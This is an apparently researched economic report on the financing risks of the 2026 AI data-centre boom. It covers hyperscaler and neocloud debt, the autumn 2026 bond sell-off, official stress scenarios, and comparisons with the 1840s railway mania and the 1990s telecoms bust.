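| Credit downgrades | Credit ratings and spreads | The Bank of England found in June 2026 that most hyperscalers had ratings of AA− or better, near the top of the scale |
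| Borrowers cannot refinance loans | Withdrawals from private credit funds | The FSB noted requests above some funds' limits in early 2026 |
| A frontier lab misses its payments | Payments due in the next year, compared with revenue and cash | Anthropic has $71 billion due, a run rate of $81 billion and over $200 billion of cash; OpenAI's costs are about twice its revenue |
| Chip rents fall | Prices for older chips and short-term capacity | Anthropic paid "significantly more" for short-term capacity than under long contracts in the third quarter of 2026 |

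Higher interest rates would have little effect on the hyperscalers at first. Two extra percentage points on $300 billion of new bonds would cost them $6 billion a year, less than 1% of their operating cash. Higher rates would hurt the hypothetical $1 billion data centre from the discussion of leases much more. Its owners keep $36 million a year after interest. If they had to replace their $800 million of debt at rates 3.5 points higher, they would keep only $8 million, and at 4.5 points higher they would keep nothing.

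Interest rates could stay high for reasons that have little to do with AI. War in the Middle East has raised energy prices, and the International Monetary Fund's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average about $96 a barrel in 2026 and $87 in 2027. The IMF's forecasts also assume that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If they don't, central banks may have to keep rates high to control inflation. The AI boom also puts upward pressure on rates, because the companies building data centres compete with governments and other businesses for the same savings.

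Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, so the other shareholders can't order a cut in spending. But they can sell their shares, which can push down the share price, and that matters more now that the companies need outside money. The Bank of England reported that Alphabet raised just under $85 billion by issuing shares in the second quarter of 2026. If its share price fell by a third, it would have to issue 50% more shares to raise the same amount. A lower share price also makes it more expensive to pay employees in shares.

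Downgrading a hyperscaler would also affect the debt of many special-purpose vehicles. They can borrow cheaply only because a hyperscaler rents or guarantees their data centre, so their debt becomes riskier when the hyperscaler's does. In February, Moody's counted $969 billion in hyperscalers' lease commitments, more than the companies' debt. A rating agency might downgrade them partly because of these commitments, but their cash flow is a good reason to wait.

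Investors may also stop buying before any downgrade. For example, an insurer that limits each borrower to 3% of its bonds must stop buying Amazon's bonds at that limit, however sound Amazon looks. The five largest hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding dollar bonds with good credit ratings at the end of 2025, but for over 15% of the new ones sold by early May 2026, according to the Bank of England. Barclays expected them to sell $240 billion of such bonds in 2026. Buyers have absorbed these sales easily so far, and spreads on highly rated bonds were still low in June.

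Riskier AI borrowers depend even more on new lending. In the first half of 2026, they sold 41% of new American high-yield bonds (those with weak credit ratings), excluding bonds that replaced old debt. Yet they made up only 1% of a leading index of such bonds at the end of 2025. The FSB found that AI companies accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025, up from an average of 17% over the previous five years. A general pause in new lending would therefore hit AI much harder than its small share of existing debt suggests.

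Such a pause could begin with investors withdrawing money from the lenders. Many private credit funds let investors withdraw up to 5% of the fund each quarter. A $10 billion fund that pays out $500 million a quarter may have little left to lend, even if every borrower is paying on time. Funds that enforce the limit keep more of their cash, but the FSB points out that this may make other investors want to leave too. A pause between 2027 and 2029 would hurt the weaker data-centre borrowers that Moody's expects to have trouble refinancing in those years.

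The length of the loans is another weakness. Most AI debt so far has paid for buildings and runs for more than ten years. The Bank of England cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. Lenders would want most of that back before the chips become obsolete, but the investors with the most money prefer longer loans. A company that takes a ten-year loan to buy chips that last five years will spend the second half of the loan paying for equipment it no longer uses.

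A lab that can't meet its commitments would probably ask its suppliers for more time before it defaulted, and a supplier with no other customer for the capacity might agree. But even if the renegotiation were friendly, cloud companies would learn that part of their order backlog was worth less than they thought. OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly 40% of the backlog at the three largest cloud companies, which would have good reason to build less if they doubted those orders.

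Falling chip rents would be the most worrying of the six signs, because they would mean computing power was no longer scarce. A neocloud can tolerate only a small fall. Say it buys $2 billion of chips with a $1.5 billion loan at 9%, which it repays in equal parts over four years. It owes $510 million in the first year. If it collects $800 million of rent and spends $200 million on running costs, it has $90 million left, so an 11% fall in rents would leave it with nothing. A long contract protects it until the contract ends or the customer fails. At present, rents indicate that computing power is still scarce. The Bank of England noted in July that customers still wanted older chips because of shortages.

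Weaker companies could cut their spending sharply without causing an industry-wide downturn. CoreWeave plans to spend about $38 billion in 2026. If it stopped buying, the four hyperscalers could make up for it by increasing their spending by just over 5%. If Oracle and SpaceX stopped too, the increase would have to be about 24%. A fall in total spending therefore almost certainly requires the hyperscalers to slow down as well, either because their customers buy less than expected or because they can no longer raise money on good terms.

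AI could also make money for its users and still disappoint the companies that build it. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that fierce competition could hold down AI companies' profit margins, and so reduce investment, even if AI delivers its expected productivity gains. For example, if five developers sold similar models at close to cost, a law firm might save thousands of hours and its clients would benefit too, but the developers would struggle to pay for their next data centres.

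### How one cut leads to another

When a hyperscaler buys less, its suppliers lose income, and some of them have to cut their own spending. Suppose hyperscalers cut their orders by $100 billion, so that equipment makers lose $75 billion of sales and builders lose $25 billion. The equipment makers had been investing 10% of their sales in labs and neoclouds, so they now invest $7.5 billion less. Each of those dollars had let its recipient borrow four more, as the owners' $200 million did in the invented project, so the labs and neoclouds spend $37.5 billion less on data centres. The equipment makers then lose more sales, which leads to a third cut of about $14 billion.

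If each cut causes another one k times as large, the cuts add up to:

total cut = first cut / (1 − k)

In this example k is 0.375, so a $100 billion cut grows to a total of $160 billion. If k were 0.5, the total would be $200 billion. As k approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

Falling collateral values would raise k. A lender that accepts chips as security might lend 75% of their value, or $1.5 billion against $2 billion of chips. If a slump lowers the price of the chips by 20% and the lender cautiously lends only 60% of their value, the same chips support a loan of $960 million, which is 36% less. Secured loans have grown faster than unsecured ones in private credit over the past decade, and the FSB warns that secured lending can contract sharply in a downturn. Opaque deals could make this worse. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, raises the risk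 that borrowers have pledged the same asset more than once, which could leave two lenders relying on the same chips.

The companies that design and build data centres are also vulnerable. Their balance sheets are comparatively weak, according to the BIS, and many have borrowed to keep up with demand. If one goes bankrupt after losing a hyperscaler's orders, its other sites may also be left unfinished, even where tenants still want them.

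A wider fall in markets would also hurt companies with no link to AI. Credit spreads usually rise when share prices fall, particularly for borrowers with weak ratings. A medium-sized manufacturer facing higher borrowing costs might then cancel a new factory and lay off staff. The hyperscalers sell advertising and software to businesses like this one, so their operating cash flow would fall too.

Cuts spread less when other buyers are waiting for chips. During a shortage, another company takes the chips that the first one gives up, and k stays close to zero. Microsoft was still waiting for late deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 and would have welcomed more capacity. Once supply has caught up with demand, the same $100 billion cut leaves chips unsold and pushes down rents for everyone. Calm conditions in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of what a cut would do after a few more years of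 building.

### Power, memory and politics

Even a company with plenty of money can't build a data centre without electricity, chips and permission. The BIS reported growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced semiconductors and grid equipment by June 2026. In discussing damaged gas-export plants, it also reported that gas turbine makers had order backlogs of three to five years. Companies that want to generate their own power for data centres have to buy from some of the same manufacturers.

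If the invented data centre waits a year for its grid connection, its owners lose $90 million of rent and still owe their banks $56 million of interest, assuming a rate of 7%. A tenant that has already bought $2 billion of chips with a useful life of five years loses a fifth of their value, or $400 million, while they sit in a warehouse. A physical shortage can therefore cause financial losses even when customers still want the computing power.

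The FSB names a shortage of electricity and an excess of data centres as possible causes of heavy losses for private lenders. The excess would be more dangerous for the financial system because it would hurt nearly every data centre owner at once. A shortage of electricity would hurt the owners of unfinished sites but help those whose data centres are already running, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

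When power and chips are scarce, companies sign long contracts to secure their share. The BIS warns that this may encourage them to invest too much and leave them more exposed if demand disappoints. For example, if three companies each expect to win the same customer and reserve power for it, two of them will have to pay for capacity they can't use.

Memory chips are a problem of price as well as supply. Higher component prices made up about 13% of the spending Microsoft planned in April, so its data centres will have to earn about 15% more to give the same return as at the old prices. Events in East Asia or the Middle East could also disrupt supply. East Asian factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and much of the region depends on oil and gas from the Persian Gulf. Chip factories also need helium, and the Middle East provides about a third of the world's seaborne helium exports.

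Local opposition would limit spending more slowly. According to the BIS, demand from data centres is already putting pressure on electricity prices, and residents who blame a data centre for their higher bills have a reason to oppose the next one. A council can refuse planning permission, and a regulator can make the developer pay for the new power lines a data centre needs. A refusal could put a small developer that has borrowed against a single site out of business, though a hyperscaler can usually build elsewhere.

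National regulation can affect revenue more directly, for example by delaying the sale of a new model until it has passed safety tests. A lab might also choose to delay a model it considers unsafe. In either case, the lab would still owe payments under its take-or-pay contracts. Anthropic's payments due in the year to September 2027 average about $5.9 billion a month, so it would owe nearly $18 billion during a three-month pause.

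The effect on Anthropic's finances would depend on what it paused. Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on internal work, while customers want more than it can supply. If it stopped training for three months, and its training chips could also run models for customers, it could rent out or sell more capacity, and its revenue might even rise for a while. If it had to withdraw a model that customers were already using, it would lose income immediately. A long pause in training would eventually hurt its finances too, because customers might move to a competitor with a better model.

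### What official scenarios assume

The Korea Times reports that the IMF's central forecast of October 2026 already assumes slower growth in AI demand, and the IMF still expects world growth to rise from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027. A slowdown in AI spending therefore need not cause a recession. The IMF treats a sudden loss of faith in AI profits as a separate risk. Its chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, listed "a reassessment of AI profitability" among the dangers to growth, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

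In October 2025, the IMF modelled a mild version of that risk, in which AI share prices fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder. Global growth in this scenario is 0.4% lower than in the central forecast. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) cited the scenario again in January. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres since the estimate was made, so the same fall in share prices might now do more damage.

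The Bank of England's July 2026 scenario is much more severe. Investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits, and the US stock market falls by 45% over six quarters. Corporate credit spreads rise by 350 basis points and the dollar stays weaker. The Bank estimated that this would reduce British output by 2.2 percentage points. Higher credit spreads account for 1.1 points of that, and lower share prices for 0.8 points.

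British banks would withstand the shock, since they have already passed tests based on worse recessions. That conclusion depends partly on the markets for American and British government bonds, which kept working well in the scenario even though government debt rose relative to GDP. The Bank of England acknowledged that strain in those markets could have made the consequences for financial stability more serious. Hedge funds with large debts trade both shares and government bonds, so losses in one market could force them to sell in the other.

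The scenario concerns a fall in asset prices and its effect on Britain, so it does not include an estimate of how far AI investment would fall. The direct effect of lower investment would be larger in the United States. American businesses spend the equivalent of 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells. If that fell by a third, total spending would drop by about 0.8% of GDP. American output would fall by less, because much of the equipment is imported, and exporters such as South Korea would share the loss. The Bank of England's results suggest that the indirect effects, through more expensive credit and lower wealth, could easily be bigger than the direct effect.

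Neither the BIS chapter nor the FSB's report gives a comparable estimate of lost output. The BIS notes that American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they used to, so a crash would cut their spending by more than it once would have. The FSB concentrates on private credit, which has never gone through a long downturn at close to its present size. Some of the people it consulted think only a deep recession would cause serious losses, while others see private credit as the most likely source of the next financial crisis.

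The BIS annual report also includes a long-run scenario in which investment stops for lack of customers. It comes from a model with two groups of households that spend different shares of any extra income. In this "demand bottleneck", AI works as well as promised, but there is too little demand to justify more capacity, so productivity stalls. This could happen if, for example, AI shifts income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to the owners of AI companies, who save more of theirs. The scenario is a projection over decades from a simplified model, so it has little bearing on whether spending falls in 2027 or 2028.

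The Bank of England attached no probability to its scenario, and the BIS and FSB gave none for the events they warned about. Analysts expected spending to keep rising, to just over $1 trillion in 2028, but that forecast is an average of central estimates and is little guide to the chance of a fall. A usable probability would need a precise event, such as the four hyperscalers spending less in 2028 than in 2027. That is less likely than slower growth, which is close to certain, and probably less likely than a sharp fall in share prices.

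## What did the market sell-off of autumn 2026 change?

In October 2026, investors began demanding much higher interest from the weaker companies in the AI boom. By early December those companies were changing how they raised money, but the largest spenders had kept their spending plans. The sell-off is only a partial test of whether tighter finance cuts investment, because companies order chips and buildings many months ahead, and a change of plans in November might not affect spending until well into 2027.

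### From the bond rout to the December recovery

Some banks were close to their limits before the sell-off. By May, JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had spent months trying to pass on parts of a $38 billion loan package for data centres tied to Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. In July, Crédit Agricole was trying to sell part of a loan because it had reached its own cap on data-centre lending, according to The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure*. The loans had become too large a share of what these banks were willing to lend to one industry, which doesn't necessarily mean they had lost faith in AI.

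Heavy selling began in the week of 12 October. New inflation figures suggested that interest rates would stay high, OpenAI had put off its share sale until 2027, and Anthropic's sales growth had slowed. Bonds that CoreWeave had sold in June at a yield of 9.675% fell in price until they yielded 15%, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. Shares in CoreWeave and its rival Nebius each fell about 15% that week. Bonds for individual projects also fell, with those for Microsoft's Project Excalibur trading below 88 cents on the dollar and those for the Meta-backed Hyperion project just under 92, according to Mint's *AI spending vs returns*.

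The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached about 1,200 basis points a year, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, or $1.2 million to protect $10 million of debt. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies a default rate of 20% a year. With continuous compounding, the chance of default within five years is 63%. Investors probably thought the real risk was lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking on risk, on top of the losses they expect.

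Third-quarter results then drove down the shares of much stronger companies. Alphabet's shares fell 13% and Amazon's 7%, and the biggest technology companies together lost nearly $900 billion of market value, according to Finance.ua. Investors were reacting partly to negative free cash flow, but also to a slowdown in Alphabet's search business and Amazon's weak forecast for holiday sales. Alphabet had spent less than analysts expected and Amazon far more, so high spending alone does not explain the declines.

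In November, politics and a scandal made the market's movements harder to interpret. AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, after American midterm elections in which anger over data centres and electricity bills helped the Democrats. A week later, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his personal conduct, while the company was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*.

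Nvidia's business showed no sign of a slump. On 17 November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The board said that day that it did not intend to reinstate Huang, but it did so six days later, according to Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026). The shares then rose by more than 25% before the market opened.

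Nvidia's shares fell from a record on 6 October to a low of nearly half that value. By 1 December they were about 34% below the record, according to HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. A 25% rise from the low would account for almost all of that recovery, so a good part of November's swing may have been a reaction to who ran the company. CoreWeave's bonds fell weeks before Huang resigned, so they are better evidence about finance.

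Banks were also reducing their risks. The Dutch bank ING put about $500 million of data-centre loans up for sale, and Barclays bought insurance on some of its AI loans, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. In a typical insurance deal, a bank passes 20% to 50% of a loan's risk to insurers and gives up 50% to 70% of what it expected to earn on that part. In return, it can lend more.

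Shares had partly recovered by December. The S&P 500 index of large American companies was about 5% below its October record, after briefly being more than 11% below it. Anthropic's shares had briefly traded below their IPO price but were now well above it. But borrowing had not become cheaper. On 2 December the US government was paying 5.08% on ten-year debt, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

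### Who pays more to borrow?

The best measure of the damage is a Reuters analysis, carried by CNA on 2 December, of 110 bonds from AI-related companies and projects. The bonds mature between 2029 and 2033. For each group of borrowers, Reuters calculated how much the median credit spread had risen in three months.

| Borrower | Rise in median spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
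| Major cloud companies as a group | 18 |
| Chip makers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave (four unsecured bonds) | 557 |

One basis point on $10 billion of debt costs $1 million a year, so the table's basis-point figures also show the extra yearly interest, in millions of dollars, on a new $10 billion loan. Amazon would pay an extra $15 million, which it would hardly notice. Oracle would pay an extra $178 million, and its debt is already far higher than the cash it generates. One of its bonds due in 2032 yielded 7.24% in mid-October, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*. If the owners of the hypothetical $1 billion data centre discussed earlier refinanced their $800 million of debt, they would pay about $9 million more a year, a quarter of the $36 million they keep annually.

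Medians keep one collapsing bond from distorting a group's result, but they hide large differences within the group. Spreads rose by 61 basis points for Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, and by 290 for the developer Galaxy's Helios campus, which is leased to CoreWeave. Lenders were evidently focusing on who would pay the rent rather than on the project itself.

The analysis leaves out private loans, which include much of the riskiest debt. It also covers September, before the sell-off began. Because a spread is measured against a safe benchmark, it doesn't reflect the general rise in interest rates, which raised costs for every borrower.

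### What dearer debt does

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5% by December. The interest on its existing bonds is fixed, so the higher yield matters to the company only when it needs to borrow more or replace an old loan.

Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $1 billion of its own money and a $9 billion loan, repaid with interest in five equal yearly payments. By the formula used earlier for the return test, it pays about $2.2 billion a year at an interest rate of 7.25%. At 17.5% it pays about $2.85 billion, or 29% more. The payments rise by a smaller percentage than the interest rate because most of the total paid is principal. Total interest over the five years rises from about $2 billion to $5.2 billion.

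The neocloud might be able to pass this cost on. If it also spends $1 billion a year on electricity, staff and other running costs, it would have to raise prices by about 20% to break even. CoreWeave told analysts that it raised prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The combined increase of about 38% would cover the more expensive loan on new contracts, but customers with long contracts at the old price would not pay more.

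If the neocloud can't raise its prices, it has to borrow less. Payments of $2.2 billion a year would have repaid a $9 billion loan at the lower interest rate, but can repay only $7 billion at the higher one. With its own $1 billion, the neocloud can then buy $8 billion of chips, a fifth fewer than it planned. If lenders refuse the loan altogether, it can buy only $1 billion, or 90% fewer. Investment therefore depends more on whether lenders will lend at all than on the interest rate they charge.

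Lenders can also refuse to lend without expecting a bust. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that "debt investors' books have become full", Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

CoreWeave is avoiding the 17.5% rate by borrowing against specific assets. It ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company at current yields through 2027, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The company expected its next loan, secured on Nvidia chips, to cost 7% to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the related capital spending.

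The secured loan is much cheaper because the lender has first claim on valuable collateral. Several of CoreWeave's loans go through special-purpose vehicles that hold the chips and a customer's contract to rent them. If the customer is Microsoft, the lender is relying mostly on Microsoft to pay its bills. These loans also help explain why CoreWeave pays more to borrow through bonds, since its other creditors can't count on the pledged chips and contracts in a bankruptcy.

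This method works only when the company has a creditworthy customer, and CoreWeave must still raise the rest of the money. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its spending in 2027. Customers and suppliers would then replace some of the funding from bondholders, so CoreWeave would depend less on the bond market but be more vulnerable if a few companies changed their minds.

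More expensive debt is hardest on companies with little profit to cover the interest. CoreWeave's interest bill of $846 million in the third quarter was already four times its operating income, and it expects to pay between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in the fourth, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, argues that CoreWeave earns a pre-tax return of only 2% to 3% on its capital, which would be too little to cover the interest even on the secured loans. His figure may be low partly because the company is growing fast, and sites under construction use up capital before they earn anything. But CoreWeave will have to show much higher returns once those sites open.

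### Did companies change their plans?

Several projects and share sales ran into trouble around the time of the sell-off, though tighter finance was often not the cause.

| Plan | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share sales by two Australian data-centre companies | Held back | Higher interest rates and a weak market for new shares |
| Edged Compute's data centre in Chicago | Opening slipped into 2028, and S&P cut the rating on its bonds from BB+ to BB | Delays to power transmission |
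| Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico | About $18 billion of loans came under strain | Delays to power-related permits |
| Some of the capacity that Microsoft rents | Slipped into the first half of 2027 | Late delivery by suppliers |

The Australian share sales described in Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* are the only clear case listed here of finance forcing a change. The change was a delay in raising money, which need not mean a cancelled data centre. The list is probably incomplete, because a small private developer that gives up on a site has little reason to announce it. The Business Times' *‘Highly selective’* reports that lenders in South-East Asia were still financing established operators in November, while smaller developers found money harder to get.

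There are also signs of a slowdown in one small part of the bond market. American sales of securities backed by data-centre leases and mortgages were 19.9% lower over the three months to early November than a year earlier. These sales raised $21.9 billion in the year to 6 November, about 3% of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026.

The hyperscalers broadly kept their plans for 2026, and those that have commented on 2027 still expect to spend more. CoreWeave, the company under the most pressure, raised the low end of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $35 billion to $37 billion, saying it could deliver equipment to customers sooner than expected.

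Nvidia also raised its revenue growth forecast from 70% to 75% for its next financial year, which runs roughly from February 2027 to January 2028. Colette Kress, the finance chief, said the forecast took account of "our customers' access to capital", according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Gains After-Hours*. The forecast is useful evidence because Nvidia sees its customers' orders before anyone else does, but the company also has an obvious interest in sounding confident and has supported some of those customers.

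The hyperscalers could still borrow heavily. By mid-November they had issued $296 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs, which had forecast $250 billion for the whole year. Goldman raised its 2027 forecast to $440 billion. On 1 December Amazon said it was seeking another $13 billion through notes that convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). In a sign of saving elsewhere, Finance.ua reports that Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees to control its budget. A company that cuts staff costs while buying more chips is protecting its AI spending, at least for now.

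The hardest-hit borrowers are too small to bring down total spending by themselves. The annual forecasts given earlier for the four hyperscalers, SpaceX, Oracle and CoreWeave add up to about $916 billion. CoreWeave accounts for 4% of that and Oracle for a little over 5%.

This leaves out many smaller neoclouds and project developers. AI-related debt sales had passed $500 billion by the start of December, and hyperscalers accounted for $279 billion of that, according to the data Reuters used. Other borrowers raised the remaining $220 billion or so, equal to about a quarter of the $916 billion. If they could raise only half as much, they would have $110 billion less to spend, which is a third of the amount by which the four hyperscalers increased their own spending in 2026. That could noticeably slow the growth of total spending, but the total would fall only if the hyperscalers' spending also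 stopped growing.

### A healthy sorting or the first stage of a downturn?

Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, thinks investors have seen too many false alarms to treat CoreWeave as proof of a bust. *AI boom or bust* (Ma, 2026) lists several earlier ones, including DeepSeek's release of a cheap Chinese model in early 2025. Each time, earnings kept growing and share prices eventually reached new highs. On this view, lenders were too generous in the spring and are now charging risky companies a sensible price. James Martin of the bank SMBC told Reuters that investors would still finance projects far from completion but wanted more compensation.

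The Reuters figures fit this view well. Investors hardly sold the bonds of Amazon and Microsoft, whereas in a general panic they would have sold those too. They also distinguished between projects with strong and weak tenants, as careful lenders should. This may help the boom last longer by stopping the weakest projects before construction starts.

Max Frumes of the credit research firm 9fin sees a turning point instead, and expects other AI debt to follow CoreWeave's into distress. In *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, Minevich (2026) expects a wave of distressed and underused projects between 2028 and 2031. He notes that global AI funding fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third. A few very large deals can dominate these totals, so they are weaker evidence than the bond prices.

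A better argument for the pessimists is that strong companies depend on weak ones. Microsoft rents computing power from CoreWeave and Nebius. If they can't borrow, Microsoft has to build more capacity itself or prepay them, and either would use up its own cash sooner. Investors also trust the hyperscalers a little less. According to Bank of America, spreads on their ten-year bonds had widened by about 0.5 percentage points during 2026, compared with 0.2 points for good industrial companies with no link to AI.

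Even Greenhaus doesn't claim that financing can keep tightening without causing harm. He said he didn't know whether the breaking point had arrived or would come if interest rates rose another 25 or 50 basis points. If the Federal Reserve raises rates in December, as traders expect, weaker borrowers will move closer to that point.

Chip rents are the best way to tell the two interpretations apart. If neoclouds build less because they can't borrow, while customers want as much computing power as before, rents should rise. If rents fall even though neoclouds are building less, demand has weakened, and the hyperscalers will probably be affected next. CoreWeave reported that rents for its older chips rose 30% to 50% from the previous quarter, which supports the sorting view. But the third quarter ended before the sell-off began, so the fourth-quarter figure will be more informative.

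CoreWeave's next secured loan is another good test of whether lenders still trust its chips and its customers' contracts. If they lend 90% of the cost at around 7%, they do, and have only turned against the company's unsecured debt. If they lend 70%, CoreWeave will need three times as much of its own money for each chip. A refusal to lend to a nearly finished data centre with Amazon as its tenant would be an even worse sign, because even a careful lender would have little reason to reject such a project.

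The hyperscalers' forecasts for 2027, due with their fourth-quarter results, will show whether the trouble has reached the companies that matter most for total spending. A lower forecast would point to a downturn if power and chips were available and the company chose not to buy them, but it would be ambiguous if the company blamed late deliveries, as Microsoft did in October.

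## What happened after earlier investment booms?

British railway shares began to fall in mid-1845, but spending on new lines kept rising until 1847. In the American telecoms boom of the late 1990s, finance and investment began to fall at almost the same time. Investment after the sell-off of autumn 2026 could follow either pattern, depending largely on how firmly companies have committed to spending.

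### British railways in the 1840s

Railway companies invested about £44 million in 1847, according to The Property Chronicle. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) puts British GDP in those years at £460 million to £600 million, so peak investment was between 7% and 10% of GDP. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts peak investment at 7% of GDP, or half of all investment in the country. About twice as many people were building railways in 1847 as were serving in the British Army.

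Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investors paid for their shares in instalments. For a typical £20 share, an investor put down a £1 deposit, and the company made "calls" for the other £19 as construction went on. Someone with £100 could sign up for £2,000 of shares and hope to sell them before the calls arrived.

These instalments help explain why construction continued after enthusiasm for it had faded. Companies kept calling for money while share prices fell for about four years. When prices bottomed out in early 1850, investment was still far higher than in 1845.

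Railway share prices began to fall before most of the new lines had been built, so poor results from those lines can't have started the fall. Calls for further payment on the shares probably contributed, since shareholders without spare cash had to sell something to pay. Later, the railways cost more to build and run than their promoters had expected, and earned less. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10%, but over the decade from 1849 they received about 2.8%, slightly less than the 3% paid on government debt.

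Economists disagree about whether investors should have foreseen this. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that reliable figures available at the time showed there would be too little demand. Others find that share prices followed dividends, growth and risk, as they would in an ordinary market.

Investment fell slowly but by a large amount. Companies invested about £180 million from 1844 to 1853, including the £44 million at the 1847 peak. They could have spent at most about £23 million a year, on average, in the six years after the peak, and that assumes they spent nothing in the three years before it. They had spent a good deal in those three years, so annual spending must have fallen by well over half by the early 1850s. Companies had built only about half of the roughly 8,000 miles of new line that Parliament had approved.

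Railway shares stayed low throughout the 1850s. Investment recovered in the 1860s, when companies again spent about £180 million in ten years. Because the economy had grown, that was about 20% of a year's GDP, compared with at least 30% the first time.

Meanwhile, the railway network roughly tripled, from about 2,000 miles in 1845 to about 6,000 by the early 1850s. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country mechanically, but "commercially, they are great failures". People often cite the railways as proof that a bubble can be worth its cost. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put this view to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles. All three were less optimistic.

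### American telecoms, 1996 to 2002

The telecoms boom began with changes in American regulation and rapid advances in technology. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006), by an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that the industry's employment grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001.

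Estimates of the dot-com boom's size depend on what they include. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note and a weaker source than official statistics, puts telecoms capital expenditure at nearly $120 billion in 2000, or about 1.2% of American GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues use a broader measure, business spending on information technology, including software, and estimate that it rose by about 2% of GDP during the boom.

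Many of the new companies had little profit to invest, so they depended on share sales, bond sales and loans from their equipment suppliers. The industry accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to Noam (2006).

Some companies planned for demand that never came. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest American carriers, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. If a company built for twelvefold growth and traffic only doubled, five-sixths of its capacity would be idle. Competitors also duplicated one another's networks. Gerena reports that so many companies were digging up streets in Washington, D.C., to lay fibre beside their rivals' that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching.

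The downturn began in the spring of 2000, when investors stopped financing young telecoms companies. Companies that needed another share sale before they could make a profit ran out of money. Employment kept growing for about a year after that, but investment then fell sharply. Noam reports that network companies halved their capital investment, while the industry's shares lost $4 trillion in value. The industry stabilised in 2004 and recovered somewhat, but did not return to the pace of the boom.

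People kept using the technology throughout. Internet traffic kept growing, though far more slowly than forecast, and customers moved from fixed lines to mobile phones. But some of the unused "dark fibre" was only put to use years later.

The effect of halving investment depends on how fast spending rose beforehand. If the four hyperscalers halved the $740 billion of capital expenditure they expect in 2026, they would still spend $370 billion, only a little less than in 2025.

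### When suppliers lend to their customers

The closest precedent for today's circular financing is the vendor financing of the telecoms boom, in which equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products. Suppose a supplier sells $100 million of switches to a new phone company and lends it the full price. The supplier reports a $100 million sale immediately but receives the cash over several years. If the phone company fails in the first year, the supplier loses most of the money and the further sales it had expected.

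Lucent, the largest telecoms equipment company in the world, made more of these loans than any other supplier. AT&T had spun it off in 1996, and Lucent's sales grew by more than 17% a year between 1995 and 1999, according to *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010). Its commitments to finance customers more than doubled in its 1999 financial year and reached $7.2 billion by March 2000, the magazine CFO reported. That was about 19% of a year's revenue. Accounting rules required suppliers to disclose little about these loans, so investors had trouble telling how much of the sales growth depended on them.

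The investor Tunguz gives a later figure of $8.1 billion for Lucent, along with $3.1 billion for the Canadian company Nortel and $2.4 billion for Cisco. European suppliers also offered vendor financing. Peterson's *Vendor finance* counts industrial companies among the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom.

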